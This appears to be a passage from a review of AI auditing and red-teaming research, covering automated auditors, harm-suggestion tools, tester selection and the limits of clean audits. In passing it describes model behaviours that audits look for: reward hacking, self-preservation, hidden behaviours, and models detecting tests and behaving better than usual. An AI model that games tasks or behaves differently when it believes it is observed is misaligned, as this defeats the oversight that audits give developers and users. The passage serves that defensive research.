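The summaries helped with one behaviour and hurt with another. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which the other agents almost never considered. Similarly, in the US Navy experiments, an early answer such as "a bakery" narrowed people's later guesses.

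Agents also mistook unfamiliar behaviour for something familiar. One model grew far more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this accurately, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. Auditors can therefore misclassify a new kind of failure even when they have an accurate description of it.

Telling an auditor what to look for can greatly change the results of an audit. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, in which a model technically completes a task while defeating its purpose. When they gave the auditor records of the model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairs of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Supplying only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the same increase.

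The auditor seems to have needed a good description of the failure more than evidence about the particular model. That is encouraging for tests of named risks, but nobody can describe a failure they have not imagined. The effect was also specific to reward hacking; Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

Claims that a tool finds "new" failures depend on how its makers define "new". *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes software that generates safety tests for AI agents and compares them with existing benchmarks. A test counts as new if the failure has a new mechanism, occurs at a new point in the agent's work or arises in a new scenario. Tests that meet this definition can reveal gaps in the benchmarks, but the definition also includes familiar failures in new scenarios.

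Labels can also hide new types of failure. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people and an AI detector look for failures in shopping agents using eight types drawn from earlier research. Without a "none of these" label, testers might force a failure of a ninth type into one of the eight. Software can also compare descriptions of failures directly, without a fixed list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this when estimating how much remains unseen.

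Another approach does not require auditors to guess which situation triggers a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a restricted form of extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal such behaviours, even when the examples do not closely resemble them. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and researchers still have to compare it with other auditing methods.

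An automated search can also fail because the tested model detects the test and behaves better than usual. Rewriting the seeds and filtering out the auditor's implausible behaviour reduced the rate at which Claude models' output suggested they were being tested by a median of 47%. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code. The average score on their measure of how well audit conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so many conversations probably still looked artificial.

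### Tools that suggest harms to developers

Some tools help developers think of harms before there is a model to attack. Rao and colleagues describe three.

- AHA! presents short stories about an AI system going wrong, and has a language model or paid online workers fill in the harm.
- FarSight shows developers news about related incidents while they build a prototype, and helps them explore who might be affected.
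- RiskRAG drafts a list of risks for a model, using other developers' model cards and the AI Incident Database.

FarSight tested its tool with 42 people who were building AI prototypes, and found that the participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. AHA! interviewed nine professionals, who said its tool had suggested harms they would not have thought of. Some also worried that people would review a long list of harms instead of thinking them up themselves. In the RiskRAG study, the main benefit was that people chose between models more carefully, which is a different outcome from finding more harms.

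These results suggest that the tools can remind people of harms they would otherwise overlook, but they do not show that any of the harms belonged to a category new to the field. FarSight and RiskRAG draw on recorded incidents, so they suit unshared risks. For instance, they could prompt the developer who warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces" to think about fraud. The language model would have to suggest any harm that nobody has recorded, because the database would not contain it.

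The best evidence on missed risk categories is still a small experiment by Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia. Teams with an AI-generated list named social and environmental risks that the other teams missed. A stronger test would give one group the AI tool and another an ordinary taxonomy, with equal time for both. Judges who did not know which group had produced each set of risks could then count the categories that appeared in neither the taxonomy nor the tool's sources.

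### Who takes part and where the findings go

Expert testers are essential when an ordinary person would not recognise the failure. OpenAI had scientists examine its o1 models' ability to develop biological experiments, because most people cannot tell a sound laboratory procedure from a useless one. But experts in one subject may miss harms in another. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most testing is in English and that most testers employed by AI companies have limited knowledge of fields such as law, ethics and history.

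People who use or are affected by a system can notice problems that experts miss. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night might recognise a growing dependence that a cybersecurity expert would not see in an afternoon of testing. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), large public red-teaming exercises have broad support, but few organisations have tried them.

It is still unclear which groups find the most new risk categories. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed differed in participants, time and access, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Researchers could give experts, ordinary users and company staff the same model for the same number of hours, then compare what each group found.

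A new finding also has to reach the people who maintain the threat model. OpenAI asks its testers to record the conversation, the category of the problem and its severity, and can turn the results into automated tests, which make it easy to check later models for the same failure. But a form with a category field encourages testers to choose an existing category, and has no natural place for a vague worry, such as that GPT-4o felt "slightly off".

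A new automated test does not necessarily update the threat model. After testers noticed GPT-4o imitating voices, for example, a test could check whether later versions do it. Updating the threat model would mean asking who could exploit the ability, perhaps to deceive a bank or a relative. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks and found that none commits to using red-team findings to update threat models, with all scoring 10% or less on that criterion. Companies may do this without saying so, but outsiders cannot rely on it.

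### Reassurance and coverage

Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people without making them much safer. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which risks testers should look for, what resources they need or how to report the results. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues still think companies can use red teaming effectively, but they object to vague claims about it that take the place of evidence.

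Practitioners accept part of the criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", an aim often called coverage. No team can know that its list of harms is complete, so testing every area on the list could cover most of the danger or a small part.

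Poor coverage matters most when red teams find nothing. It is no reason to doubt the failures they do find, because one clear recording of a model imitating its user's voice proves that the problem exists.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds nothing. The table shows how much this should reassure the developer, assuming the audit never raises false alarms. The first two detection rates are the best tool's average and the average for the hardest models in AuditBench.

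| Chance that the audit would find the fault | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 8% |
| 0% | 10% |

Even the best of these rates only cuts the danger by about half. The last row applies to a fault the audit could not detect, for example because it appears only when hundreds of agents work together and the testers examined one agent at a time.

Developers could make clean results more informative by planting faults in copies of the model and reporting how many the red team found. The report should also state how long the testers had, what they could access and which areas they left out. Ideally, people outside the company would choose the faults, because employees would tend to plant the kinds of failure the company already looks for.
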